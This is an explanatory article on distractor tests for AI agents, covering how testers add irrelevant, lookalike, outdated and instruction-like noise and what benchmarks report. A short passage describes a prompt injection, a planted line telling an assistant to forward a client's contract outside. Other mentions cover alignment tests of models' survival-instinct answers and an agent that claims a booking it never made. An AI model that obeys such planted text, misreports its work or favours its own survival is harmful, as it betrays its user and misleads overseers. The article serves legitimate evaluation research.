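# Distractors and irrelevant noise in tests of AI agents on long tasks with several threads

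## What is a distractor test, and what kinds of noise does it use?

A distractor test measures whether an AI system still does a task correctly after a tester adds material the task does not need. The tester gives the system the same task with and without the extra material and compares the results. Early tests gave language models school mathematics problems with one useless sentence in each. Newer ones use AI agents, which read mail, edit files and operate software on someone's behalf. The office inboxes and company code these agents work with usually mix the few things a task needs with old drafts, other people's projects and notes for somebody else.

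### Agents, contexts and pass rates

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, reading the results and acting again. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes agents more briefly in its guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is any function that the model can call, for instance to search an inbox or change a calendar entry. The model writes a call, software runs it and returns the result as text or a screenshot, and the model reads the result before writing its next step. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, manages what the model sees and runs its actions.

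The context is all the text the model can see at a given step, including instructions, messages, tool results and its own earlier output. Engineers measure its length in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The context grows as the loop runs because the harness keeps adding results to it. An irrelevant message that enters at the third step is therefore usually still there at the thirtieth, along with anything the model wrote about it, unless the harness has cleared or summarised older material. One context can also hold several tasks or conversations, each called a thread.

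A trajectory is the full record of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results in one run. After the run, a grader (a program, a person or another language model) marks the task as solved or unsolved. The grader needs to check what happened as well as what the agent wrote. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that may say it has booked a flight, when the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The pass rate is the share of runs that the grader marks as solved. Model outputs vary, so testers often run each task several times.

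A distractor test compares an agent's pass rate on the original task (the clean condition) with its pass rate on the same task with noise (the noisy condition). Noise is anything the tester adds or corrupts, including broken tools. A distractor is one kind of noise. It is added material that the task does not need and that may draw the agent away from it. If an agent passes 80% of clean runs and 60% of noisy ones, its pass rate has fallen by 20 percentage points, or by a quarter of its clean value.

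That fall is informative only if little else has changed. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) took 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with graders) and made twelve altered copies of every task, each differing from the original in one component. Ten models then ran the original and altered tasks in the same harness, and the same grader scored both.

### An invented inbox

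In this invented example, Dana manages projects at a small design firm, and an AI assistant can search Dana's email, open shared files and edit the calendar. Dana writes: "Please move my Marlow Foods meeting to the day they asked for." The meeting is in the calendar for Monday 11 May at 10:00. In its latest email, Marlow Foods asks for Thursday 14 May at the same time. The assistant has to find that email and change one calendar entry. The grader checks that the meeting is now on 14 May and that nothing else in the calendar, inbox or folders has changed.

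In the clean version, the inbox contains only the client's latest email. In the noisy version, it covers three projects: packaging for Marlow Foods, a showroom for a different client, Marlow Floors, and the design firm's own office move. The tester has added four distractors to the noisy inbox, each of a different kind.

The office-move thread is **irrelevant filler**. Its forty messages are about desks and van hire, and nothing in them bears on the client meeting. In *WinSyn*, Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) used similar filler in the artificial company email archives they generated to test question-answering agents. It consisted of out-of-office replies, personnel announcements, maintenance notices and social events. They accepted these messages without further checks, reasoning that such messages make no factual claims about the projects.

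The Marlow Floors thread is harder to dismiss because that client has also asked to move a meeting, to Wednesday 13 May. It is a **lookalike distractor**, which resembles the needed evidence but does not answer the task. Papers usually call this a hard negative. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compares hard negatives with random documents and random chat histories. Sutradhar and colleagues made lookalikes by inventing a parallel team with overlapping vocabulary, so that "Dashboard 2.0" appears alongside "Reporting Dashboard". *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), which tests models that search the web, uses a language model to change one condition in the question, such as "worldwide" to "in the United States". The testers then collect real web pages that support an incorrect answer.

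The third distractor is in the right thread, where Marlow Foods had asked for Tuesday 12 May a week before its latest email. This is **outdated or false information**. An agent can handle an outdated statement, which was once true, by putting the messages in date order. Dates may not help with a fabricated statement, which was never true, so the agent has to weigh one source against another. The web-search paper includes both kinds. Its testers looked for real pages older than the correct document, and they had a language model fabricate evidence by swapping a name or other entity in the correct evidence. Sutradhar and colleagues built a milder form into their email threads, where someone makes a mistake and a later message corrects it.

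The last kind of noise is an **unrequested instruction**. A file of meeting notes in the project folder contains the line "When you are finished here, archive the Spring Drafts folder." The instruction is harmless, but Dana did not give it, and the agent can move the meeting without following it. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) similarly define their distractors as directives unrelated to the user's goal and unnecessary for the task, and place them in files and command output.

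The dates in the example all differ so that the tester can infer which distractor misled the agent. If the meeting ends up on 13 May, the agent probably followed the wrong client's request; if it ends up on 12 May, the agent probably followed the old one. An archived folder suggests that the agent followed the line in the notes. The effects of filler are harder to trace. If an agent stops early or misses the one email it needed after reading forty messages about desks, the tester can't determine why from the calendar alone.

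*Caution for the Environment* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on screenshots with pop-ups, fake search results and similar clutter, and sorted each action into one of three classes: faithful to the user's goal, distracted, or invalid. Clicking on an advertisement and clicking on empty space are both failures, but only the first is evidence that the advertisement distracted the agent.

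### Where noise enters

The same irrelevant sentence can reach an agent by several routes. In the invented inbox there are six.

| Place of entry | What a tester can add there | In the invented inbox |
|---|---|---|
| User message | Background that the request does not need | Dana's request opens with a long complaint about the removal van |
| Earlier conversation | Finished requests, small talk, other topics | An hour ago, Dana and the assistant discussed Marlow Floors |
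| Tool results | Extra or misleading hits | A search for "Marlow" returns both clients |
| Files | Old versions, stray notes, directions for others | The meeting notes contain the line about archiving a folder |
| List of tools | Near-duplicates and unrelated tools | `create_event` stands beside `update_event` |
| Screen | Notifications, dialogs, other windows | A software-update dialog covers part of the calendar |

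Xu and colleagues add noise to the user's request, the written procedures for the task, the earlier conversation, and the tool descriptions. They have a language model pad the user's request by putting at least 300 words of plausible backstory in front of it, repeating the core requirement, or digressing about other workflows. They pad the earlier conversation with unrelated threads and side quests that the speakers have already resolved, while keeping every fact that the task needs.

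The list of tools is perhaps the least obvious place for distractors, since it contains no documents. But the model reads each tool's name and description as text, and a wrong tool can look right. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) describes a set of 100 artificial tools with many distractors, such as a tool that creates an event when the task is to update an existing one, or two email-search tools with nearly the same name. In Dana's case, an agent that picked the wrong calendar tool would leave two Marlow Foods meetings instead of one.

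Agents that operate a computer through its screen face a different kind of noise, which appears while they work. *ENVS* (2026) introduces OSWorld-Noisy, a version of the desktop benchmark OSWorld that simulates a second, harmless user on the same machine. This user takes notes in one program and browses folders in another. Notifications and dialogs also pop up, and occasionally something moves or partly covers the agent's window.

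Where a distractor is placed affects whether the agent sees it. Text in the user's message is in the context from the first step, but a line in a file enters the context only if the agent opens the file. An agent that never opened Dana's meeting notes can't be said to have resisted the instruction in them. To account for this, Mavali and colleagues put a unique marker in each addition and check whether it appeared in the agent's terminal output.

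There is also some evidence that where an alteration is made matters more than its type. Xu and colleagues found that two alterations at the same place tended to hurt the same tasks (an average rank correlation of 0.45), slightly more than two alterations of the same type at different places did (0.37). The gap is small and its 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.15, so the evidence is weak.

### Tool failure and attacks

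Many tests of agents under difficult conditions mix distractors with tool failures, although an agent could be very good at handling one and poor at handling the other. A distractor adds information but leaves everything the agent needs available, so the agent has to select what is relevant. A tool failure takes information away. If Dana's email search returns an error or only half of the messages, the agent has to notice the gap and try again or ask.

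A combined score hides this. For example, the "tool noise" category in *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes failed and incomplete responses as well as redundant and misleading ones. Xu and colleagues separate missing, redundant and incorrect information. Only the redundant type is distraction in the strict sense, because incorrect information replaces a true statement that the agent then has to do without.

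Separating the three types mattered in their October 2026 results, averaged over five models: Qwen3.8-Max, the Flash and Pro versions of DeepSeek-V4, and two generations of Kimi (K2.6 and K3). On APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and corporate law, redundant information did the most damage. On Toolathlon, which has tasks across many software applications, missing information did the most damage, and removing something from the user's request was far more harmful than any other alteration. A reader who saw only the overall fall on Toolathlon might conclude that the agents were easily distracted, even though their largest problem was a lack of information they needed.

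An attack is different again because someone designs it to achieve a goal. In a prompt injection, someone plants text where an agent will read it, to make the agent serve that person instead of its user. A line in Dana's meeting notes that told the assistant to forward the client's contract to an outside address would be an attack. The line about the Spring Drafts folder is probably a colleague's reminder. Ma and colleagues drew this distinction in 2024 by specifying a benign user, a benign agent and an environment that is "not malicious" but contains unrelated content. *RealGUINoise* (2026) also lists whether disturbances are benign or adversarial among the main ways tests of screen-operating agents differ.

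Distractor tests and security tests differ in where the text comes from, which the agent cannot always see. An agent that obeys any instruction it finds will both archive the folder and forward the contract. The two kinds of test still support different conclusions. A security test has to allow for the worst case, because an attacker can keep rewriting the text until something works, while a distractor test covers the irrelevant material that ordinarily builds up in a working environment.

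### From school mathematics to agent tasks

GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context) set the pattern for distractor tests of large language models. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) started with 100 school mathematics problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. They added one irrelevant sentence to each problem and checked by hand that it was acceptable English and left the answer unchanged. They produced 58,052 altered problems by varying the sentence's topic, the names in it and the size of its numbers, and used 4,000 of these problems in their experiments.

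In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, so she spends $48 a year. The added sentence is about her neighbour, who buys shampoo every ten months. With it, the model answered $96, $192 and $960 under three prompting methods. In the last case, it mistook the neighbour's ten months for Maria's.

Shi and colleagues mainly used OpenAI's code-davinci-002, which has long been superseded. With chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning step by step, it solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. It scored only 6% on a stricter measure, which counts an original problem as solved only if the model gets every altered copy of it right. Much of the gap between 72.4% and 6% is arithmetic. Each problem had about 40 altered copies, and a model with an independent 72.4% chance of getting each copy right would almost never get all 40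 right. The 6% does show that the model could solve a few problems whichever sentence was added.

The drop from the clean score may partly reflect the test's design, since the researchers had picked problems that their methods could solve, which made a high clean score likely, and any change to the wording might have cost some accuracy. But the content of the added sentence also mattered. The model solved 80.7% of the altered problems when the sentence was off topic (somebody's shoe size, say) and 63.1% when it was on topic, though both groups had an extra sentence. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised overall accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, and a majority vote over 20 answers raised it to 88.1%.

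The OEDD corpus (Operationalize Experience Despite Distraction) made distractor tests more like agent tasks. George, Sypherd and Cashman (2024), in *Probing the Capacity of Language Model Agents to Operationalize Disparate Experiential Context*, wrote scenarios in which an agent already has a history of interactions, and human annotators validated them. The model reads this history and chooses the better of two actions. To choose well, it must combine separate pieces of the history with a distractor present.

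George and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three models did worse than random choice when the history was longer than 1,615 tokens, the decisive conclusion depended on two separate facts, and a trivial red herring came afterwards. A model that had only lost track of the evidence should score near 50% when choosing between two actions, so a lower score suggests that something led the models to choose the wrong one. Because the three conditions were combined, this result alone does not show how much the red herring contributed.

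Neither dataset let a model act for long. GSM-IC poses a single question, and in OEDD the researchers wrote the agent's past in advance. Later work moved to full agent tasks, and by October 2026 Xu and colleagues were testing models such as GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 on jobs that take many tool calls. In these tasks the agent creates its own history by choosing which files to open and which searches to run, so two runs of one task may reach the same result by different routes. This also makes distractors harder to check. Shi and colleagues could read an added sentence and see that Maria still spends $48, but a distractor in a working inbox could block one route to the answer and leave another open.

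## How do designers add noise without making the task unsolvable?

In the invented inbox, a tester might add one more piece of small talk. An hour before the request about Marlow Foods, Dana tells the assistant about a cousin's wedding and about being away from Wednesday 13 to Friday 15 May. The remark doesn't mention the client, but it breaks the test because Marlow Foods wants to meet on 14 May. A sensible assistant would now ask Dana before changing the calendar. The grader still checks for a meeting on 14 May, so it would fail that assistant and pass one that had forgotten about the wedding.

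A noisy task is solvable if an agent can still complete it correctly with the information it can reach. Solvability is the main constraint on noise, because testers can meaningfully compare clean and noisy pass rates only if an agent could pass both versions. Wang and colleagues argue that solvability lets testers attribute a failure to the agent's fragility rather than to an invalid task. If the noise removes or contradicts something the agent needs, the agent will fail even if it ignores every distractor.

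The information needed to solve the task has to stay available, and the answer used for grading has to stay correct. The added text also shouldn't give the answer away, because that would make the task easier and could hide the effect of distraction. Noise for an agent can run to thousands of words and arrive over dozens of steps, so designers need a procedure for adding and checking it.

### Noise that leaves the answer in place

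Some types of noise threaten solvability more than others. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a traveller asks how many suitcases a flight reservation allows. The clean result from the reservation tool lists an economy ticket with one bag. They also show five noisy versions of that result:

| Type of noise | What the tool returns | Can the agent still find the right number? |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant information | One bag, among log numbers, time stamps and a debug entry | Yes |
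| Misleading signal | One bag, with a note that passengers on similar routes can often bring more for free | Yes |
| Incomplete response | One bag, but no cabin class, and the record breaks off early | Yes |
| Execution failure | An error message: the service is unavailable | Only if a later call works or another source has the number |
| Erroneous output | A first-class ticket with three bags | Only if another source has the true number |

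An agent that answers "three" after seeing the erroneous output has read the result correctly, and the example contains no second source that could correct the error. The misleading note is a fair distractor because the same result still contains the true allowance.

### Tuning noise against a reference agent

Wang and colleagues want noise that is hard even for strong agents and doesn't favor any of the agents they test. They annotate large logs of real interactions between users and agents by hand, count how often each problem occurs, and select kinds of noise that are both common and disruptive to the interaction. They arrive at the five kinds of tool noise in the table and five kinds of user noise: ambiguous instructions, contradictory instructions, redundant information, drift to other topics, and questions that probe the limits of what the agent knows. In the suitcase example, the traveller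 drifts to other topics by also asking about airline meals and aisle seats.

A language model then writes the noise. It takes a user message or a tool result and returns a noisy version. The testers freeze the model's parameters and change only the instructions in its system prompt.

They tune this prompt by trial. A reference agent works with the noisy inputs, the testers measure how far its performance falls, and they revise the prompt to make the fall larger. They give OpenAI's o3 as an example of a reference agent. The formula for the search is:

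$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{deg}}\big(A_{\text{ref}},\ \mathcal{G}(x;\theta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{I}_{\text{solvable}}\big(\mathcal{G}(x;\theta)\big) = 1$$

- $x$ is what the agent would have received at some step: a user message or a tool result.
- $\mathcal{G}$ is the frozen model that writes the noise, and $\theta$ is its system prompt.
- $\mathcal{G}(x;\theta)$ is the noisy version of $x$ that the model writes under that prompt.
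- $A_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference agent.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{deg}}$ is the amount by which the noise lowers the reference agent's performance.
- $\mathbb{I}_{\text{solvable}}$ equals 1 if the input remains solvable and 0 if it does not.
- $\arg\max_{\theta}$ picks the prompt that makes the fall largest, and $\theta^*$ is that prompt.

Among the prompts whose noise leaves the task solvable, Wang and colleagues choose the one that lowers the reference agent's performance most. They then freeze this prompt, $\theta^*$, and use it for every agent they evaluate. They expect noise that reliably disrupts a very capable agent to be hard for others too.

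Using a fixed prompt to generate the noise prevents testers from tailoring it to each agent, but it doesn't give every agent the same text. The noise writer adds noise to the message or tool result an agent is about to receive, and agents that run different searches get different results.

For Dana's assistant, $x$ could be the result of an email search for "Marlow". An early prompt might add messages about office chairs, which the reference agent ignores. A revised prompt adds a note that the firm usually sees food clients on Wednesdays, and the agent sometimes picks 13 May. The task is still solvable because the client's request for 14 May is in the same search result. A third prompt changes the date in the client's request itself, and the agent fails every time. Without the solvability condition, which rules this prompt out, it would be the most damaging one so far.

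The search can therefore favor prompts that make tasks unsolvable in ways the solvability check misses. Suppose one prompt produces only fair distractors, and the reference agent fails 20% of the tasks. A second prompt produces equally hard distractors but also makes one task in ten unsolvable, and the check misses this. The agent fails all the unsolvable tasks and 20% of the others, for a total of 28%, so the search selects the second prompt. A check that is rarely wrong on random text could be wrong much more often on text selected for making agents fail. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they compute the solvability indicator, so it is hard to judge how reliable it is under this selection.

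### Sampling text and filtering it

Lee and colleagues avoid this pressure because they don't search for the most harmful text. They add noise to eleven existing datasets that cover question answering with documents, reasoning, alignment and tool use. For irrelevant filler, they give each question either 100 random documents or 20 random conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs. They then check the sampled text with a language model and fixed rules, and find neither the question nor anything relevant to it.

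Lookalike distractors need a closer check because they share the question's topic. Some of the datasets already had them. For most of the others, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a long document that seems useful but has no bearing on the answer. A language model then received the question, the correct answer and the distractor, and made two checks:

1. Does the distractor leave the original question and its answer unchanged?
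2. Does the distractor contain or imply the correct answer?

Lee and colleagues discarded any sample that failed either check. This removed 2.7% of the data, or about 77 samples, and left 2,766.

Applied to the inbox, this recipe would put twenty strangers' conversations about cooking and homework before Dana's request. A lookalike might be a long memo on how the firm reschedules client meetings. The second check should discard a memo that says the firm is expecting Marlow Foods on 14 May. The first check might well miss the wedding, because Dana's remark names neither the client nor 14 May. The checking model would have to work out that the leave covers the day the client wants.

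The checks are also poorly worded. The prompts describe the distractor as an "incorrect option", as if it were a choice in a multiple-choice test. One criterion is that if the answer is a date, the distractor must be a date too, which makes sense for an answer choice but is odd for a long document. The low removal rate could mean that Gemini wrote few bad distractors or that the filter missed some.

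The position of harmless text can also spoil a task. Lee and colleagues found that models tended to answer the last message of a random conversation when it came after the question. A request at the end of the context can reasonably be mistaken for the current one. They considered the resulting drop in performance unintended and put all distractors before the question.

### Fixing the answer before adding the clutter

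Another approach is to decide what counts as correct before adding noise. In *Hy-MultiTurn*, Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) built a Chinese-language benchmark of 209 long conversations in which the right final reply depends on details from much earlier. They first write the relevant turns and the final request, and fix the answer and the scoring criteria. They then insert from about 5 to more than 40 irrelevant turns, including small talk, venting and unrelated small jobs. An audit checks that these turns neither change nor reveal the answer.

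In one conversation, the user mentions cat hair on the couch in the second turn. Some forty turns later, after chat about skincare, television dramas and a yoga class, the user asks for ten flowers for the home and suggests lilies, which are lethal to cats. If designers added a turn about giving the cat away, lilies would become acceptable and the test's fixed answer would be wrong. In a similar case from their own audit, Ye and colleagues reject any inserted turn that implies the user is an adult, because the task, which is about livestreaming, depends on the user being in seventh grade.

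For Dana's request, the tester would first fix the correct outcome: the meeting is on 14 May at 10:00 and nothing else has changed. The tester would then add turns in which Dana complains about the removal van, asks where to have lunch and wants help with a birthday card. An auditor who reads the wedding remark has to check whether the correct outcome is still the same, and this check should catch the remark.

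An auditor who considers one turn at a time could still miss a conflict that arises only when two turns are combined. For example, in one inserted turn Dana plans to take off the day after the office move, and in another the move is on 13 May. The auditor would accept both because each is harmless alone, but together they put Dana out of the office on 14 May.

After the audit, Ye and colleagues selected the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates based on the performance of a panel of models whose identities were hidden. They kept tasks that were difficult and that separated stronger models from weaker ones. This carries some of the same risk as tuning the noise, because a task with a wrong reference answer also looks difficult. To reduce this risk, they had people inspect a sample of failures and remove those caused by faulty scoring. The benchmark's leaderboard covers only the finished conversations,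 so a low score could come from either the underlying task or the inserted turns.

### Near misses on websites

*Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) relies more on human judgement. In its 750 tasks, an agent reviews Wikipedia edits, handles refunds and fraud cases for an online shop, or moderates a forum. The agent has to find the pages with the evidence that settles a case, and what it sees first often points to the wrong decision.

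The distractors are near misses, such as a customer order that raised a similar alarm but turned out to be harmless, or a forum thread that shares keywords with the post under review. People picked some from similar cases with different evidence, and a language model wrote others. The researchers then filtered the model-written ones by hand for plausibility and for "evidentiary contamination", so that none would interfere with the evidence that decides the case. They mixed the two sources to stop agents from solving tasks by matching keywords.

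A second annotator reviewed every task, confirmed the correct decision and flagged anything ambiguous. Written policies made these judgments less subjective. In the shop, for example, a refund above $100 needs a manager's approval unless the customer has been a VIP for more than two years. On a sample of tasks, the annotators agreed 89% of the time. Few disagreements were about which evidence mattered. Most were about whether an action was the best one or merely acceptable, so the grader gives 0.8 of a point to certain alternative decisions.

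In Dana's case, a tester would look through the firm's old mail for a near miss, such as a request from Marlow Foods' finance department to move a call about an invoice to Friday 15 May. A language model would write more messages like it, and the reviewer would then have to catch any that change the correct answer. For example, if a colleague of the client replies to the latest email with "Could we say Friday instead?", the message looks like another near miss, but it is a newer request about the right meeting. 14 May is then no longer clearly the correct date. Making a distractor more tempting also brings it closer to real evidence, so reviewers need to read the hardest ones most carefully.

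Every task in Sakib and colleagues' study contains distractors, and the two main test conditions differ in the hints the agent receives. The results therefore can't show how much better the agents would have done without distractors.

### Choosing between random, log-based and tuned noise

Random text is the easiest noise to add and the least likely to break a task by accident. If an agent does worse with unrelated conversations in its context, irrelevant text is enough to hurt it, though the extra length alone might be responsible. If it does equally well, that is only weak evidence about how it would handle a real inbox, because real clutter shares names, dates and projects with the task, and randomly sampled conversations rarely do.

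Noise based on logs is closer to what agents meet at work, but how close depends on what the designers take from the logs. Wang and colleagues take the categories of noise and have a model write the wording. They also choose categories partly for the trouble these cause, so the mix of noise may be harsher than in ordinary use.

Ye and colleagues identified six recurring kinds of failure in failed chatbot conversations. They then wrote or rewrote every test dialogue, because raw logs are hard to reproduce and mix several causes of failure. They checked the six kinds against a separate sample of 1,875 conversations, drawn from a pool likely to contain problems. Of the 1,354 with a substantial model error, 643 (47.5%) fitted one of the six kinds. This is good evidence that the failures are real, but it doesn't show how often irrelevant turns caused them.

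Tuned noise is best for finding out whether any harmless text can disrupt a capable agent. Coping with it is a harder test than coping with random conversations. The drop in performance depends on both the agent and how hard the testers searched for disruptive text, so it doesn't show how often Dana's assistant would go wrong on an ordinary Monday. A sample of real office clutter would be a better starting point for estimating that, with random text as a comparison.

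The most direct check for any of these kinds of noise is to solve the noisy version of the task. One run that reaches the right outcome by using the right evidence shows that the task is solvable, even if a filter or an auditor concluded otherwise. Failed runs don't prove that a task is unsolvable, because a task that every agent fails may be either broken or very hard. Ye and colleagues drop tasks that all models fail if the failures reveal nothing useful about the models. That removes broken tasks, but it may also remove some fair ones that no current model can do.

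## How much do irrelevant and misleading texts lower success?

The measured effect ranges from almost nothing to the loss of most of a model's score, depending on the text, the task and the model. In January 2026, Lee and colleagues found that unrelated documents lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's average score by 9% and that lookalike distractors lowered it by 38%. Six months later, in *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found that 10,000 tokens of meaningless text changed GPT-5.5's average accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points. Agents that make many tool calls often lose a fifth of their score or more under noise, but the usual figures also include the effects of broken tools and missing information.

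### Seven models in NoisyBench

NoisyBench, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues, has eleven datasets. In three of them (SealQA, MultihopRAG and Musique), the model answers questions from supplied documents. Three test reasoning with BBEH-Mini's logic puzzles, the 2025 AIME mathematics contest and GPQA-Diamond's science questions. Three are multiple-choice tests of alignment. The last two are the retail and airline parts of TauBench, in which an agent uses tools to handle customers' requests.

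Every question appears in four conditions: clean, with random documents, with random chats, and with a lookalike distractor. These are the average scores, with the fall from the clean score in brackets:

| Model | Clean | Random documents | Random chats | Lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 (−9%) | 62.5 (−20%) | 48.0 (−38%) |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 (−8%) | 56.9 (−19%) | 45.6 (−35%) |
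| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 (−25%) | 59.4 (−18%) | 47.6 (−34%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 (−15%) | 54.9 (−24%) | 50.2 (−30%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 (−15%) | 49.3 (−16%) | 35.0 (−41%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 (−23%) | 46.5 (−20%) | 32.7 (−44%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 (−64%) | 23.0 (−29%) | 6.3 (−81%) |

Lookalikes lowered all seven models' scores more than any other type of distractor. A high clean score did little to prevent this loss. Gemini-2.5-Pro had the highest clean score but lost a larger share of it to lookalikes than gpt-oss-120b did.

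In their abstract, Lee and colleagues report a drop of "up to 80%" in state-of-the-art models, and they kept that figure in the ICLR 2026 version. The figure comes from the last model in their table, a distilled model (a small one trained on the output of a larger one) that is not state of the art and was already weak without distractors. Its average fell so far partly because Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which one very low score can drag down, and the model's score on TauBench retail fell from 10.2 to 0.8.

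The drop also varies widely by task, which the averages don't show. With lookalikes, Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 87.3 to 37.4 on Musique but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on the mathematics contest. DeepSeek-R1 fell more in mathematics, from 76.0 to 41.4, than on Musique, where it went from 80.0 to 67.2. So testers can't assume that two models will be weak on the same tasks.

TauBench is the closest of these tasks to the work of Dana's assistant. In its retail part, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 74.8 in the clean condition, 70.4 with random documents, 40.0 with random chats and 25.2 with lookalikes. In the same conditions, gpt-oss-120b scored 67.8, 56.9, 32.2 and 25.4. These scores are pass^k, the chance that k repeated runs all succeed, which falls faster than the single-run pass rate when k is above one. Even so, random chats lowered the scores much more than random documents did, though neither has anything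 to do with the customer. This may be because old chats are full of requests, and the retail agent's job is to respond to requests.

### Does random text cause misalignment?

Lee and colleagues also conclude that random distractors alone can "induce misalignment", meaning that they can make a model behave in ways its developers tried to prevent. They base this on BBQ, a test of social bias in question answering, on which they report that Gemini-2.5-Pro's score fell from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1's from 93.0 to 33.7.

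Both low scores come from the lookalike condition, where the distractors resemble the theme of each BBQ question. The two models dropped much less with random texts, scoring 90.0 and 87.0 with random documents and 84.0 and 85.0 with random chats. Random documents did hurt some small models badly on BBQ. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, for example, fell from 82.0 to 54.0.

NoisyBench's other two alignment tests, Self-Awareness and Survival-Instinct, give the claim more support. Both use multiple-choice questions to look for potentially harmful tendencies. Random chats lowered both scores for all seven models. Random documents lowered both for every model except DeepSeek-R1, which stayed at 100. Some of the falls are large:

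| Survival-Instinct score | Clean | Random documents | Random chats | Lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 84.4 | 79.3 | 53.7 | 82.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 71.7 | 66.1 | 49.1 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.6 | 100.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.7 | 49.5 | 56.7 | 67.1 |

Random text therefore does change the answers to these tests, and for these four models random chats did more harm than lookalikes. It is harder to say whether the models became misaligned. Blind guessing is an unlikely explanation, because Lee and colleagues by default give a model eight tries at a question and count it as solved if any try is correct, so a model that guessed afresh each time would nearly always be right once. But a model could also fail all eight tries by choosing the same option letter every time, or by replying to something in the old chats, and neither would be good evidence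 of its attitude to survival. Someone would have to read the wrong answers to find out why the models failed.

### Small average changes can hide large ones

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang put about 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words, made from random letters, before each question. Such text has even less content than a random document. They tested eight models on four question sets, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. For each question, they compared 20 answers without the pseudo-words to 20 with them, the latter spread over ten different pseudo-word texts.

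For question $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the share of correct answers when the pseudo-words are present. With $N$ questions, the average change and what the researchers call instability are:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta_i \qquad\qquad \text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|$$

Suppose a model's success rate falls from 90% to 60% on one question and rises from 40% to 70% on another. The average change is zero, but the instability is 30 points. The researchers also report the average fall among the worst-affected tenth of questions. Chance differences between two sets of 20 answers would make both the instability and this average fall positive even if the pseudo-words had no effect, so the researchers estimate how much chance adds from the clean answers and subtract it.

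On GPQA-Diamond, the results for five of the models were:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Average change | Instability | Fall in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.0 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite did better with gibberish in front of the question. Mistral-Large-3 lost only 3 points on average, but it lost 53 on the worst-affected tenth of questions. The affected questions differed from model to model. On the MMLU-Pro question set, the average correlation between two models' score changes was 0.00, so testers can't use one model to identify which questions will be affected for the others.

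These average changes are much smaller than those in NoisyBench, where random documents lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 84.4 to 72.0 on the same science questions. Newer models probably don't fully explain the difference, because GPT-4.1, which like Gemini 2.5 dates from 2025, also lost at most 0.9 points to the pseudo-words. Other differences between the experiments could matter too, since Lee and colleagues used real documents and set reasoning effort to high where they could.

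For an agent, the flips matter more than the average because its steps depend on one another. In a set of independent questions, gains on some cancel losses on others. But if Dana's assistant picks the wrong meeting at step four, a lucky improvement at step nine won't undo the mistake.

Text on the right topic can still greatly lower the scores of some recent models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (November 2026) describes a base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. The developers gave it factual questions along with related documents that did not contain the answers. Its score fell by 30–40% relative to the same questions without documents, but by only 10% after they trained it on similar cases. The test is a little unfair because the prompt first gives four worked examples with documents that do support the answer, which may lead the model to rely on the documents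 again.

### Do tools help when the context is noisy?

Lee and colleagues gave their reasoning models a retriever, a calculator and a multi-step workflow. The tools improved performance in the clean condition but lowered it in all three noisy conditions. Lee and colleagues suggest that the agents trusted tool results too readily, carried half-formed wrong conclusions into later steps, and called the retriever repeatedly, which added more irrelevant text.

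Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, ran a similar comparison and found that the tools could be a problem even without noise. To make their Sem-Distractor data, they added distractor sentences to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and to HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several passages. They used four types of sentence: background on the topic, paraphrases of the evidence, similar facts about other people, and hedged rumours. In a problem about Natalia selling clips, for instance, the similar fact is that Marcus sold clips to different customers last summer.

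Each model solved the GSM8K problems either by plain step-by-step reasoning or with a calculator. The noisy columns below are averages over the four types of distractor:

| Model | Clean, no tools | Clean, calculator | Noisy, no tools | Noisy, calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 93.2 | 75.4 | 90.1 | 76.9 |
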